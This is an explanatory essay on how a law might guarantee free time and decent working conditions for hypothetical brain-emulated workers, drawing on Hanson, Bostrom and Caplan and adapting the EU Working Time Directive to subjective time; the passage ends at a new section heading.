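# Leisure and working-condition standards for emulated workers: how to write them and check that they are kept

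## Emulated workers and why their free time might need a law

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulated worker would be an emulation that does paid or forced work, such as writing code or drafting contracts. The employer would control far more than an office manager does today, including the worker's surroundings, how fast time passes for them and the hardware they run on. No country has a law about such workers. A law could guarantee them free time, limit how fast and how long an employer may run them, and forbid employers to alter their minds to make them more compliant. The main argument for such a law is economic and concerns what happens to wages when an employer can copy a worker as easily as a file.

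### Copies, speeds and saved states

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that gets the same outputs by other means is a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The difference matters for labour law because an emulated lawyer would presumably have the lawyer's own need for rest and her own reasons to object to a seventh working day, while a program trained on her letters might only reproduce the way she complains.

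In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes how engineers might create emulated workers, which he calls "uploads". They would learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change state as they interact. Then they would take one real brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. The builders would therefore not need a theory of thought, and they would have little ability to redesign what they had copied. The worker would start with ordinary human motives, including the wish for time off.

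Such a worker differs from a biological one in three ways, the most important being that it can be copied. A technician could read out the state of a running emulation and write it to new hardware while the original kept running. Each running instance is called a copy. Two copies start identical and diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one original person, or from one stored snapshot, form a lineage. A new copy can start work at once, without a childhood or training.

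An emulation's speed is its subjective time (time as it experiences it) divided by clock time (time as the outside world measures it). If an emulated accountant running at speed 1,000 receives a set of books at nine in the morning, she has lived through 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks, by ten o'clock. A free weekend of 48 subjective hours would keep her client waiting for less than three minutes, but it would still cost money to run. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulated workers, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, probably from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If so, a subjective hour costs about the same in hardware at any speed, and an hour of leisure uses as much computing as an hour of work.

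An employer could also restore an emulation from a saved state, a stored snapshot from which new copies can start. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save one at least every five subjective minutes. Saved states would protect workers against accidents, but they would also let an employer do a reset, which replaces a running copy with an earlier saved state, so that everything since then is lost. An employer could also use a saved state to start a short-lived copy for one task, then delete or retire it. Hanson calls a short-lived copy a "spur" and any emulation an "em".

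### The state of the research

Brain emulation has progressed roughly as far as the fruit fly, which researchers have only partly emulated. Complete maps of a nervous system's neurons and connections, known as connectomes, exist only for small animals, and the largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In September 2026 researchers published a map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reported. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells, and he states that "we have not uploaded flies". In March the company Eon Systems had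 seemed to claim that it had uploaded one. Yet its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes that learning, hormonal change and internal state are largely missing from its model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, and that the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. In a preprint, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team reported training a simulated worm's nervous system to walk a virtual fly's body, which suggests that a walking fly is weak evidence of a faithful fly brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's own head of engineering agreeing that his model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". A Stanford project that began in November 2026 will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative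 aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), but such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a statistical model and not an emulation. The research roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a functional digital twin of the human brain at a twenty-year horizon, and even that need not be a copy of any particular person.

### Why wages would fall

Hanson assumes that emulation will arrive before AI can do most human jobs, since otherwise few employers would want an emulated person. Progress in AI has made this assumption look less likely to hold than it did in 1994, and everything that follows depends on it.

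Hanson asks the reader to imagine an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start from scratch while she keeps her job, spouse and possessions. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living, below which its life would not be worth having. A shortage of savings does not stop the copying. If contract lawyers earn comfortably more than that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to begin in debt for its own hardware, because it could repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

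Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers pay slightly. The original still gains from making another copy until pay has dropped to her minimum. Most emulated lawyers may find copying themselves distasteful and refuse, but a few willing ones are enough to drive pay down, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep it high. Wages for contract law should then fall quickly to near the lowest that any one capable emulated lawyer will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of those still working would be copies of a single person.

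Hanson distinguishes two floors that wages could fall to. The first depends on people's values, with copying stopping when nobody capable thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The second is subsistence, the point at which a lower standard of living would reduce a worker's output so much that they could not pay even for that lower standard. An emulated worker's subsistence wage just covers the computing and upkeep needed to keep them running. Hanson grants that if values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling well above subsistence, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for so little.

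Hanson expects selection to change workers' values. The people who will work for least make the most copies, and a copy inherits its original's values far more exactly than a child inherits a parent's. Lenders speed this up, since the safest borrower is a capable worker with few demands. Soon most of the working population descends from the few people who were readiest to live hard. Selection favours the lineage that earns the greatest long-run return on its investments, which include new copies, new skills and "leisure" (the quotation marks are Hanson's). It does not favour misery as such, and he does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. Selection removes consumption that does not add to this return, which he calls "frills". Workers would keep an evening's rest that improved the next morning's work, but lose an afternoon's fishing that they merely enjoyed.

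A law would have to deal with the effect of low pay differently from the effect of selection. In a footnote Hanson mentions a standard economic model in which a person's welfare is a product of powers of leisure and consumption, LᵃCᵇ. Someone with T hours to divide between work and leisure, and no income except wages, does best by taking L = T·a/(a+b) hours of leisure. This amount does not depend on the wage, which is how he explains why people have not taken much more leisure as they have grown rich. The model omits a cost that emulated workers face, since they must pay for hardware in every hour they run, including leisure hours. If we add an hourly running cost r (an extension that is not Hanson's) and write w for the hourly wage, the best choice becomes L = T·a/(a+b)·(1 − r/w). At a wage of four times the running cost, the worker takes three quarters of the leisure they would take if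 running cost nothing. At twice the running cost they take half, and as the wage falls to the running cost they take none.

So poverty would shorten leisure but not end it, as long as wages stayed a few times above the running cost. Selection removes the rest by lowering a, the weight that the worker places on free time, because lineages with a smaller a are cheaper to hire and therefore multiply.

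Hanson himself points out a gap in the argument. As with software, training a worker is expensive and copying one is cheap, so a lineage may want to sell its labour well above the cost of one more copy to recover the cost of training. To hold that price, it might decide centrally how many copies to make. Lineages that managed this could keep some comfort for their members, including free time, without any law. They would still have to compete with other lineages that have the same skills.

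### Working life in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book applies this argument to daily life. He estimates that once emulations of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. In an interview, MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said more starkly that wages would barely cover the cost for an emulation to exist. If an hour's pay covers four hours of running, a worker can pay for a day with six hours of work, but if it covers little more than one, the worker has almost no free time.

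His emulations are workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day. Eight hours of sleep would leave four hours of off-duty time, meaning time when the worker is running, awake and free to choose what to do. They would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, and most would be at a subjective age of 50 or more, when their productivity peaks. Only a few people alive today would have descendants in this workforce, and most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive lineages.

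In Hanson's account, emulations would be poor only in that their pay would be close to their costs. They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and they would spend their leisure in very beautiful virtual surroundings. He thinks most of them would find it good to be an emulation, although whether the work would be unpleasant is still disputed.

Only a minority of workers in the book have a 12-hour day. Short-lived copies do most of the work. A worker makes them at the start of the workday, and they end or retire by the time it is over. Many of their tasks take a single subjective hour. Hanson supposes that emulations would regard such an ending less as a death than as part of their life they choose not to remember. A rule based on hours per day would barely affect a copy that exists for only one hour.

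All these figures are guesses, and they rest on Hanson's usual assumption that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, which he makes because it simplifies the analysis. The long hours are therefore his estimate of what would happen without effective labour law, and they are not evidence that such a law would fail.

### The employer who grants free time

An employer who gives emulated workers free time for its own sake may face higher labour costs than its rivals. In an example with invented figures, hardware costs one unit per subjective hour and pay just covers the hardware. One employer's staff work 12 hours in every 24, sleep for eight and have four hours off, so each hour of work costs 24/12, or two units. A rival's staff work 16 hours and sleep for eight, so each hour of work costs 1.5 units. The first employer's labour costs a third more, and free time covers its cost only if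 it makes each working hour a third more productive. If it does, the rival has reason to copy the practice and no law is needed. Otherwise, the first employer must charge more, accept a loss or cancel the free time.

Other rivals might avoid running workers overnight by saving the state of one who has just woken up, starting a copy from it, running the copy for an hour of work and deleting it. These rivals would pay little more than one unit per hour worked, half what the generous employer pays. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three.

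Workers who insist on leisure face the same obstacle. A lineage that refuses to work without evenings off has in effect raised its price, and it loses jobs to a lineage that does not. Even if every employer and every worker would like a world with more leisure, none of them can bring it about alone. This is the familiar argument for limiting hours by law, because a rule that binds all competitors at once keeps any of them from gaining an advantage by cutting leisure.

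Hanson would resist the conclusion. He does not see the copied workers as victims of low pay, since a person who agrees to it has shown that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents prefer children to a richer life without them. He also doubts that restrictions would hold. He warned that a ban on uploading or copying in some countries would only delay the practice until another country went ahead, and that even a world government might miss covert copying. He allows that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but thinks the surveillance it needs would be hard to manage. A standard for free time would face a similar difficulty, since work can move as data to wherever the rules are loosest.

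An employer who did not relocate and accepted the rules could still get around them, for example by coercive editing, which means changing an emulation's mind without valid consent so that it works harder or objects less. Hanson foresaw a crude version, in which someone applies the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restores the subject to the same starting point and tries again until something works. He did not advocate this, and suspected that human values are varied enough to make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it worked, someone somewhere would use it. A worker edited in this way might sincerely turn down the free time that the law provides.

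The employer could also secretly cancel the free time. Hanson noted that torture of an upload would leave no direct physical evidence. After a missed weekend, even the worker would not remember what happened, because a reset to Friday evening deletes that memory. An inspector would need information that the employer cannot alter. One candidate is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running and an outsider can check it.

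## Deciding what the standard should protect

People could want free time for emulated workers for three reasons: to prevent suffering, to let workers decide how much they work, or to keep play, friendship and art alive in an economy that pays for none of them. For human workers, an ordinary weekend serves all three. An employer of emulated workers could serve some of these aims and not others. It might keep its staff contented without giving them a weekend, copy only people who turn weekends down, or provide a weekend in which nobody does anything they enjoy. Unless the drafter has decided what the free time is for, nobody can say which of these employers has broken the law.

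### Preventing suffering

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers how emulated workers would feel in an unregulated economy. He warns against imagining oneself in their place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but that does not show how an emulated worker would feel. He gives only a little more weight to surveys of living people, who rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and whose recent feelings average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Emulated workers might work much harder than these people but also be free of illness and hunger.

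He sets the surveys aside mainly because owners could adjust a worker's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. It would then be hard to tell from outward conditions how the worker felt. An owner who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood produced the most work, so predicting how happy the workers would be requires finding out which mood is most productive in each job.

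Most people in most places are at least moderately happy, but Bostrom considers this weak evidence that happiness would be useful in emulated workers. A disposition that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna might not help a modified emulation at a virtual desk. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed other people that someone was healthy and well regarded. If so, humans are more cheerful than their work requires, and an owner would have no obvious reason to keep emulations that cheerful.

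In Bostrom's grim case, happy workers waste energy and have creative ideas that their employers do not want, and the best worker in most jobs is sullen or anxious and focused only on finishing without mistakes. He compares this life to running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles and no break until death, more than 49 years away. In his cheerful case, the most productive state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness". Nobody falls ill, and workers live in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon because virtual scenery costs little. Bostrom does not say which case is likelier, because he thinks nobody knows. He therefore recommends keeping a way to intervene if things go badly, and perhaps an "escape hatch" that would let workers end their lives if they had become permanently worse than death.

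In the grim case, a law against suffering would matter a great deal, but free time might not be the best remedy. Four hours off in every 24 would give the worker a break and then return her to the same conditions. A limit on how bad a working state an employer may impose would help her more.

A law against suffering would secure no free time for workers who are always happy. An employer could set an emulated translator's mood to joyful eagerness and have her work every waking hour, and an inspector looking for suffering would find none. The employer could argue that evenings off would make her slightly less happy, which would be a sound objection if happiness were all that mattered. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that a world of constantly contented workers might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds, though moral theories disagree about which grounds.

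An employer might not even need to alter a worker's mood. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, imagined a worker who spends a month in a simulated paradise and three weeks with a motivational coach, and then saves her state. A copy started from that state is always rested and eager, and is reset to it after each big job. If an employer used the saved state for 10,000 working days (an invented figure), the seven weeks of preparation would add about seven minutes of running time to each day. Every copy would feel as if she had just come back from holiday, though none would ever have an hour off. The commenter thought nobody would call this a life worth living if a company owned the worker, but the objection cannot be that she feels tired or sad.

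A law aimed only at suffering would therefore limit how bad work may feel, ban the use of pain to motivate workers, and give them some way to stop. It might not mention hours. It would also let employers edit workers' minds to make them cheerful, and could even encourage this, so the drafter would still need a separate rule about workers' consent to changes to their minds.

### Whether the workers have chosen their hours

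The translator's employer could also point out that she agreed to the job. Hanson would accept much of this argument, since he holds that people who agree to live as many poorly paid copies have shown that they prefer it. He also expected selection to produce workers who mostly value life even when it is hard or short. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group page on Bostrom's book, reproduces Hanson's appeal to people who dislike this future. He compares them to parents thinking of disowning a child, and advises them to first see the new era as its residents would and learn what those residents enjoy and take pride in. He does not claim that anyone who still objects afterwards is wrong.

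However, one person consents to the copying and another, the copy, does the work. A commenter in the same reading group pointed out that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about how the copy would live, because an egoist may not care what happens to it. The copy inherits that egoism, but the working conditions are now her own, so she may care about them a great deal. A law that protected choice would have to ask each copy after she had started work, and treat the original's consent as weak evidence of what the copy wants.

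The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a colleague of Hanson's, disputed the whole picture of willing workers in a series of blog posts. In the first, a review of *The Age of Em*, he asked why employers would not simply copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", and why they would not threaten their workers with hunger, pain or death. Hanson had argued in the book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests it does not work well. Caplan replied that they avoid it because their workers would quit.

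In July 2016 Caplan set out his reasoning in steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would their legal systems.
2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, they would follow their own interest, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. Apart from such barriers, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an owner does not know how much each of them can do.
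4. Copying removes that ignorance. An owner could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and then demand the same from every other copy under threat of pain.
5. Human control would probably last, because kind treatment would cost more as the number of workers grew, and workers bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He does not find this alarming, because he doubts they would be conscious. Later that month, he wrote that he expected people to treat them worse than animals, and closer to the way players treat video game characters.

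The fourth step depends on how much owners know about what their workers can do. If an owner threatens to kill every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile, he has to kill nine tenths of them. Owners who could not tell a lazy slave from a weak one therefore lost a good deal by punishing harshly, and many mixed threats with rewards. An owner who knows exactly what a copy can do can set a quota the copy can meet, so he rarely has to carry out the threat.

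Hanson's first answer, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, was that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical jobs, and that the few hundred most productive people alive, who are the best guide to emulated workers, do not work out of fear. Caplan objected that this evidence comes from people who are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly under threat of execution, though he admitted that they were a single example. He granted that Soviet and Nazi camps usually produced little, but attributed this to their purpose, which was to crush enemies. One of Caplan's readers, John Hare, offered a small counterexample. He had employed a man on work release from prison who did not dare to disagree with him, since any complaint could send the man back to a cell. The man got more done later as a free employee.

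Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights that an owner can combine in different ways. Under full control, the owner holds all three rights and uses pain to force particular actions, as on galleys, in silver mines and on cotton plantations. Under mixed control, slaves decide many details of their work and keep some income. This was more common in domestic service and in complex jobs that required judgement. Some owners took a fixed payment or a share of earnings and otherwise left slaves to find their own work and lodging, much as a lender treats a debtor. Others sold the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates for a ransom.

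Hanson argues that full control is inefficient for complex jobs, and that most emulated workers would have complex jobs. Milder arrangements do not need slavery, because an ordinary debt gives the lender most of the same benefit without harming the worker's motivation. He adds that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and in the American South. Owners obtained most of them through war, which he expects to be rare. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he also argues against Caplan's first two steps. The earliest scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone killed them against their will.

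Some of this history is wrong. Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) put the enslaved share of the population at 25 per cent or more across the Southern states and 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson had also wondered whether poor credit markets explained why Southern owners did not turn their slaves into debtors, but Hansen cited historians who have described the well-developed credit markets that financed slave purchases. That would leave Hanson's other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

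The correction does not refute Hanson's point about complex jobs, but it suggests that full control can be profitable on a large scale where work is uniform and easy to measure. Some emulated work would be like that, especially the work of short-lived copies who each do the same one-hour task, because an owner could compare thousands of them. Long-lived workers in varied jobs would be harder to control this way. Another of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, noted that a human owner who checked once a day would see fast workers only once every few years of their own time. Hanson also concedes two points that matter to anyone drafting a law. He expects monitoring workers and preventing their escape to become easier, and he grants that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every job in which slavery was profitable.

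A commenter on Hanson's post doubted that slavery would be profitable at all when wages are close to subsistence, since the owner has to pay to run the slave anyway and the cost of watching her could use up any surplus. A worker who sleeps for eight hours and works for 16 has to earn 1.5 times her hourly running cost to pay for her day. At that wage a free worker already works every waking hour, so an owner would gain nothing by owning her. At four times the running cost, six hours of work pay for a day, and a free worker has ten waking hours left. An owner would gain those ten hours, which are the hours a leisure standard would protect.

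Caplan and Hanson agree that being able to leave a job keeps a worker from becoming a slave. Caplan thinks that a credible threat to quit greatly increases what workers get, and Hanson writes that the harder it is to change jobs, the closer a worker is to slavery. If the aim is to protect choice, the right to leave would come before any rule about weekends. An emulated worker who quits also needs a computer to run on, or she stops running.

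*To What Working Conditions Can We Consent?* (Arnet 2025) describes several ways of protecting people who agree to bad jobs. A government can set limits such as maximum hours, strengthen workers' bargaining power, or improve the options of anyone who refuses the job, for example with a basic income. Improving emulated workers' options could be cheap, because a worker used to running at 1,000 times human speed could live at human speed for about a thousandth of the cost while she looked for another employer. But *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) argues that any programme that guaranteed emulations a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. A participant in the reading group proposed paying one income to each lineage, however many copies it contained. This would remove the incentive to multiply but would leave individual copies dependent on the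 rest of their lineage.

### The worker who does not want time off

A right to leave does not help a worker who has no wish to leave. The translator may have disliked holidays long before she was scanned. Nobody has threatened her or changed her mind; an employer chose her for this trait and made a thousand copies. Such a person need not be strange. Hanson points out that between about 1820 and 1850 men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he adds that most people we celebrate today tend to be workaholics, and that it would be odd to see no value in emulations who resemble them.

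Caplan thinks that choosing whom to emulate could achieve what slave owners achieved by force. Owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" because a docile slave is cheaper to keep than one the owner has to frighten, and he thinks emulation would be a quicker way to get docile workers. The comparison accurately describes what the owner gains, but a breaker overrode a person's wishes, while a recruiter finds someone whose wishes already suit the owner. A law against coercive editing would therefore not affect selection. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan as saying that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no simple standard theory can settle it.

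Asking the translator for her consent would not help either. Arnet contrasts consent in medicine, where a patient may accept surgery as the least bad option, with consent to sex, where both people ought to want it. He wonders whether consent to work should be more like the second. The translator is enthusiastic, so she passes even this stricter test, but her enthusiasm could still mislead. Another commenter on Hanson's blog distinguished workaholics who enjoy their work from those who use it to cope with something else. She might also fear being replaced by a more willing copy. An inspector could in principle test for this fear by adapting Caplan's method of testing copies. The inspector would start several copies from one saved state, guarantee some of them their jobs whatever they answered, and see whether those copies asked for evenings off more often. However, each test copy would be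 a person with the same claims as any other worker, so this could not be a routine check.

If the translator's refusal is sincere, the drafter has to decide whether she may waive her time off. If she may, the right will not last long, because workers who insist on their evenings off will lose their jobs to her copies. If the law forbids it, she loses something she values and gets nothing she wants in return. The ban then has to be justified by its benefit to other workers, who would like an evening off but cannot take one and keep their jobs while they compete with her.

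This is a respectable reason for a compulsory limit and is consistent with caring about choice, but it holds only while some workers still want time off. Once selection had replaced them all with people like the translator, a compulsory evening off would protect nobody's choice, and a legislature that had waited until then would hear no demand for one. Someone who cares only about choice would have to accept a world without leisure if everyone in it sincerely preferred it.

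### Activities that nobody pays for

Bostrom's 2004 paper gives a reason to object even to that world. In his "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, he lists things that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport. Much of the meaning of human life arguably depends on them. People are inclined towards them because the inclinations helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not always do so. The most successful way of life might be endless, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom thinks that such a world would have lost a great deal of what gives life value, even if the workers were conscious, willing and content.

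Bostrom considers the hopeful possibility that dancing, joking and dressing up might survive as hard-to-fake signals of ability, much as a peacock's tail signals fitness. He cannot rule this out but is sceptical. Caplan's argument about information gives another reason for doubt, because an employer who can test a few dozen copies of a worker does not need such signals to judge her ability.

Bostrom also sees no practical and ethical way to keep workaholics out of the population, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. People who love leisure might survive the competition only by losing their desire for it or permanently suppressing it.

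Hanson expects less to disappear than Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who predicted that employers would drug and alter emulations until they thought only about their task. Hanson replied that breaks raise productivity even in well-motivated workers, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. He offers no long-term assurance. Even if he is right, the market would keep only as much rest and friendship as was profitable. A commenter in another Overcoming Bias thread predicted that leisure would quickly vanish except as a luxury for the richest and as forced, work-related "play".

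Compulsory leisure could fail to protect the activities on Bostrom's list, which matter because people do them for their own sake. No law can make anybody do that. If a law sends a translator to a virtual beach from six until ten, and she spends four hours wishing she were at her desk, her employer has complied but she has done nothing on the list. The employer may even benefit if she comes back fresher. Some workers might learn to like their evenings, but only if they remember the earlier ones. A worker whom the employer resets every morning would start over each day.

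Compulsory leisure does more for workers who already love music or fishing. Suppose that a lineage of musicians insists on a 12-hour working day and a lineage of workaholics works for 16 hours. As in the earlier comparison of two employers, the musicians' labour costs a third more, and employers stop copying them. A 12-hour limit on both lineages removes this difference. The workaholics get only the outward form of leisure, because they want nothing from their four extra free hours, but employers keep copying the musicians, who go on playing. The protection is incomplete, since the workaholics may keep some of their advantage by spending their evenings recovering or planning the next day.

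Bostrom's own remedy is similar but does not depend on hours. He proposes changing social conditions so that people who pursue such activities can compete in at least some parts of the economy, for example by subsidising them and taxing more efficient ways of organising a mind. A law with this aim could leave most workaholics alone and fund enough room in the economy for everybody else. He doubts that private spending would be enough, because a million people might want playful minds to exist in the distant future while each knows that one contribution would make almost no difference. He also thinks the policy would fail without worldwide coordination, and this need for coordination affects what a standard would cost the first country to adopt it.

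A single statute could serve all of these aims if each clause states its aim, because an inspector would need different evidence to show that each aim had not been met.

| Aim | Rule implied | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering | A limit on how bad work may feel, a ban on pain as a motivator, and a way for the worker to stop | Workers are in distress, or want to stop and cannot |
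| Protecting the worker's choices | Time off that each copy can take or refuse without penalty, and a right to quit with hardware to run on | Copies who ask for time off lose their jobs, or those who want to quit have nowhere to run |
| Keeping unpaid activities alive | An hours limit that nobody can waive, or public money for lineages that pursue these activities | Lineages that enjoy leisure dwindle, or workers use their time off only to recover for work |

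## Writing the rule on off-duty time

A drafter can take most of the hours from existing labour law. The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003), the Working Time Directive, entitles every worker to at least 11 consecutive hours of rest in each 24-hour period. Once a week, the worker also gets 24 uninterrupted hours on top of the daily 11, for a total of 35. Anyone whose working day lasts longer than six hours must have a break, and the average working week may not exceed 48 hours, including overtime. Under one of the recitals, rest must be expressed in days, hours or fractions of them. These units are ambiguous for an emulated worker, who may live through a thousand hours during one hour on the employer's clock.

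### From clock time to subjective time

Suppose a country copied the directive unchanged and its courts read the hours as clock hours. An emulated worker at 1,000 times human speed could then work for 13 clock hours, or 13,000 subjective hours, before her daily rest began. That is almost 18 months of continuous work, followed by 15 months off. A worker at one hundredth of human speed would experience the 11 clock hours of rest as less than seven minutes.

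The law should therefore count subjective hours. An inspector who has only the employer's clock can divide the required rest by the worker's speed to find how long it should take on that clock. At speed 1,000, the directive's main periods shrink as follows.

| Period in the directive | Subjective time | Clock time at speed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rest | 11 hours in every 24 | 39.6 seconds in every 86.4 |
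| Weekly rest | 35 hours in every seven days | 2 minutes 6 seconds in every 10 minutes 5 seconds |
| Average working week | At most 48 hours | At most 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| Longest standard period for averaging the working week | Four months | Just under three hours |
| Annual leave | Four weeks | About 40 minutes |

The division works only while the speed is constant. If it varies, the inspector has to multiply each stretch of clock time by the speed during that stretch and add up the results. Otherwise, an employer could log 39.6 seconds of rest for a worker whose usual speed is 1,000 but secretly slow her to speed 100, giving her 66 minutes off instead of 11 hours. Hanson expects workers usually to run faster during leisure than at work. That would be harmless under a subjective rule, and it would bring the worker back to her desk sooner.

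Together, the converted hours leave more free time than the daily rest alone. A person who sleeps for eight hours has only three waking hours in an 11-hour rest. Daily and weekly rest together would still allow a 78-hour working week, with 34 waking hours off. The 48-hour limit raises the waking hours off to 64. Hanson's emulated workaholic, who works 12 hours in each subjective day, would comply with the daily rule but exceed the weekly limit by 36 hours if she worked all seven days.

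Averaging weekly hours over four months creates a risk that human workers do not face. An employer could run a copy for 78 hours a week for ten weeks and delete her before the lighter weeks began. She would have worked 780 hours, less than the roughly 835 that a full four months allows. The directive also lets some employers postpone rest if they grant an equal period later. For workers whom an employer can delete, the law should average hours only over the weeks a copy has lived, and it should not let employers postpone rest for long.

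### What counts as off-duty time

The EU Working Time Directive defines a rest period as "any period which is not working time". This works for human workers because their lives continue when they stop working, and the employer does not decide whether they are conscious. But an employer could pause an emulated worker and claim that she was resting, since she was not working. She would feel nothing during the pause, and when restarted she would be exactly as tired as before and halfway through the same thought. A definition of rest for emulated workers therefore has to require more than the absence of work. During rest, the worker should be running, awake, free to choose what she does, able to reach other people, and able to remember the time afterwards.

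Requiring her to be awake means the law must treat sleep separately, because the directive's 11 hours cover both sleep and leisure. Otherwise, an employer who found a way to shorten an emulation's sleep could fill the spare hours with work, or could meet the whole obligation by running her asleep. To keep the human balance between sleep and leisure, a drafter could require three waking hours off each day, plus whatever sleep the worker needs.

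An emulated worker's freedom to choose how she spends her time off depends partly on whether her employer can call her back. European courts have dealt with a similar question about stand-by duty. In guidance published in 2023, the European Commission explains that time on call at a workplace away from the worker's home counts entirely as working time. Stand-by elsewhere counts if the employer's constraints have an "objective and very significant impact" on how freely the worker can manage that time and pursue personal and social interests. The test of constraints suits emulated workers better than the test of location, because a worker's home and office may run on the same rack of the employer's machines. If the employer may summon her at one subjective minute's notice, she cannot start a film or a serious conversation, and the evening should count as work.

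In another European case, the Hungarian railway company MÁV-START argued that it owed an employee no daily rest next to his weekly rest, because he already got at least 42 hours off each week. According to PwC's *ECJ right to limitation of maximum working hours*, the court treated daily and weekly rest as separate rights. Daily rest must directly follow a period of work and let the worker leave the working environment for a number of consecutive hours. An emulated worker would need an equivalent of leaving, such as a place that the employer cannot enter or send messages to.

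Distance and differences in speed can make it hard for an emulation to reach other people. Hanson estimates that two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality, because signals take time to travel. At that speed, a reply from a friend 10,000 kilometres away would take more than a subjective minute, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light. Friends who run at different speeds can hardly talk at all. An employer could therefore isolate a worker by moving her to a distant data centre or by running her in the evenings at a speed that nobody she knows can afford.

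Copying also makes friends scarce, because the copies share the same ones. If an employer made 1,000 copies of a translator and gave them all the same evening off, they might all want to call the same sister. If she had eight free hours, each copy could have about 29 seconds with her. Hanson expects employers who need large numbers of identical workers to copy whole teams together, and the members to socialise mostly with one another. This would help, as long as the employer gave the team its time off together.

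A long weekly rest probably matters more for friendship than short daily ones do. Hanson reported on Overcoming Bias that, in the American Time Use Survey of 2010, Americans slept 8.4 hours on an average weekday and 9.3 on an average weekend day, and spent almost the same time eating on both. Socialising took 33 minutes on a weekday and 64 on a weekend day, while religious activities took about 5 minutes and 19. These averages cover everybody aged 15 or over, employed or not, and churches hold their main services at weekends whatever hours people work. Still, the figures fit the idea that people short of time protect sleep and meals and give up company, so a drafter who cares about friendship should not let employers split the 35-hour block into daily portions.

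The requirement that the worker remember her time off is the most disputable of the five, because an evening she later forgets was still pleasant while it lasted. A law that aims only to prevent suffering could count that evening in full. But keeping up a friendship or learning a sonata depends on remembering earlier evenings, and a worker who always forgets her evenings cannot tell anyone whether she had them. A reset that deletes the evening also alters her mind without her agreement, which falls under the ban on coercive editing.

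The law should count only the off-duty hours a copy has had since she was started. A copy started from a worker saved at the end of a holiday remembers time off that she never had, so memory alone is not enough.

### Why one copy cannot rest for another

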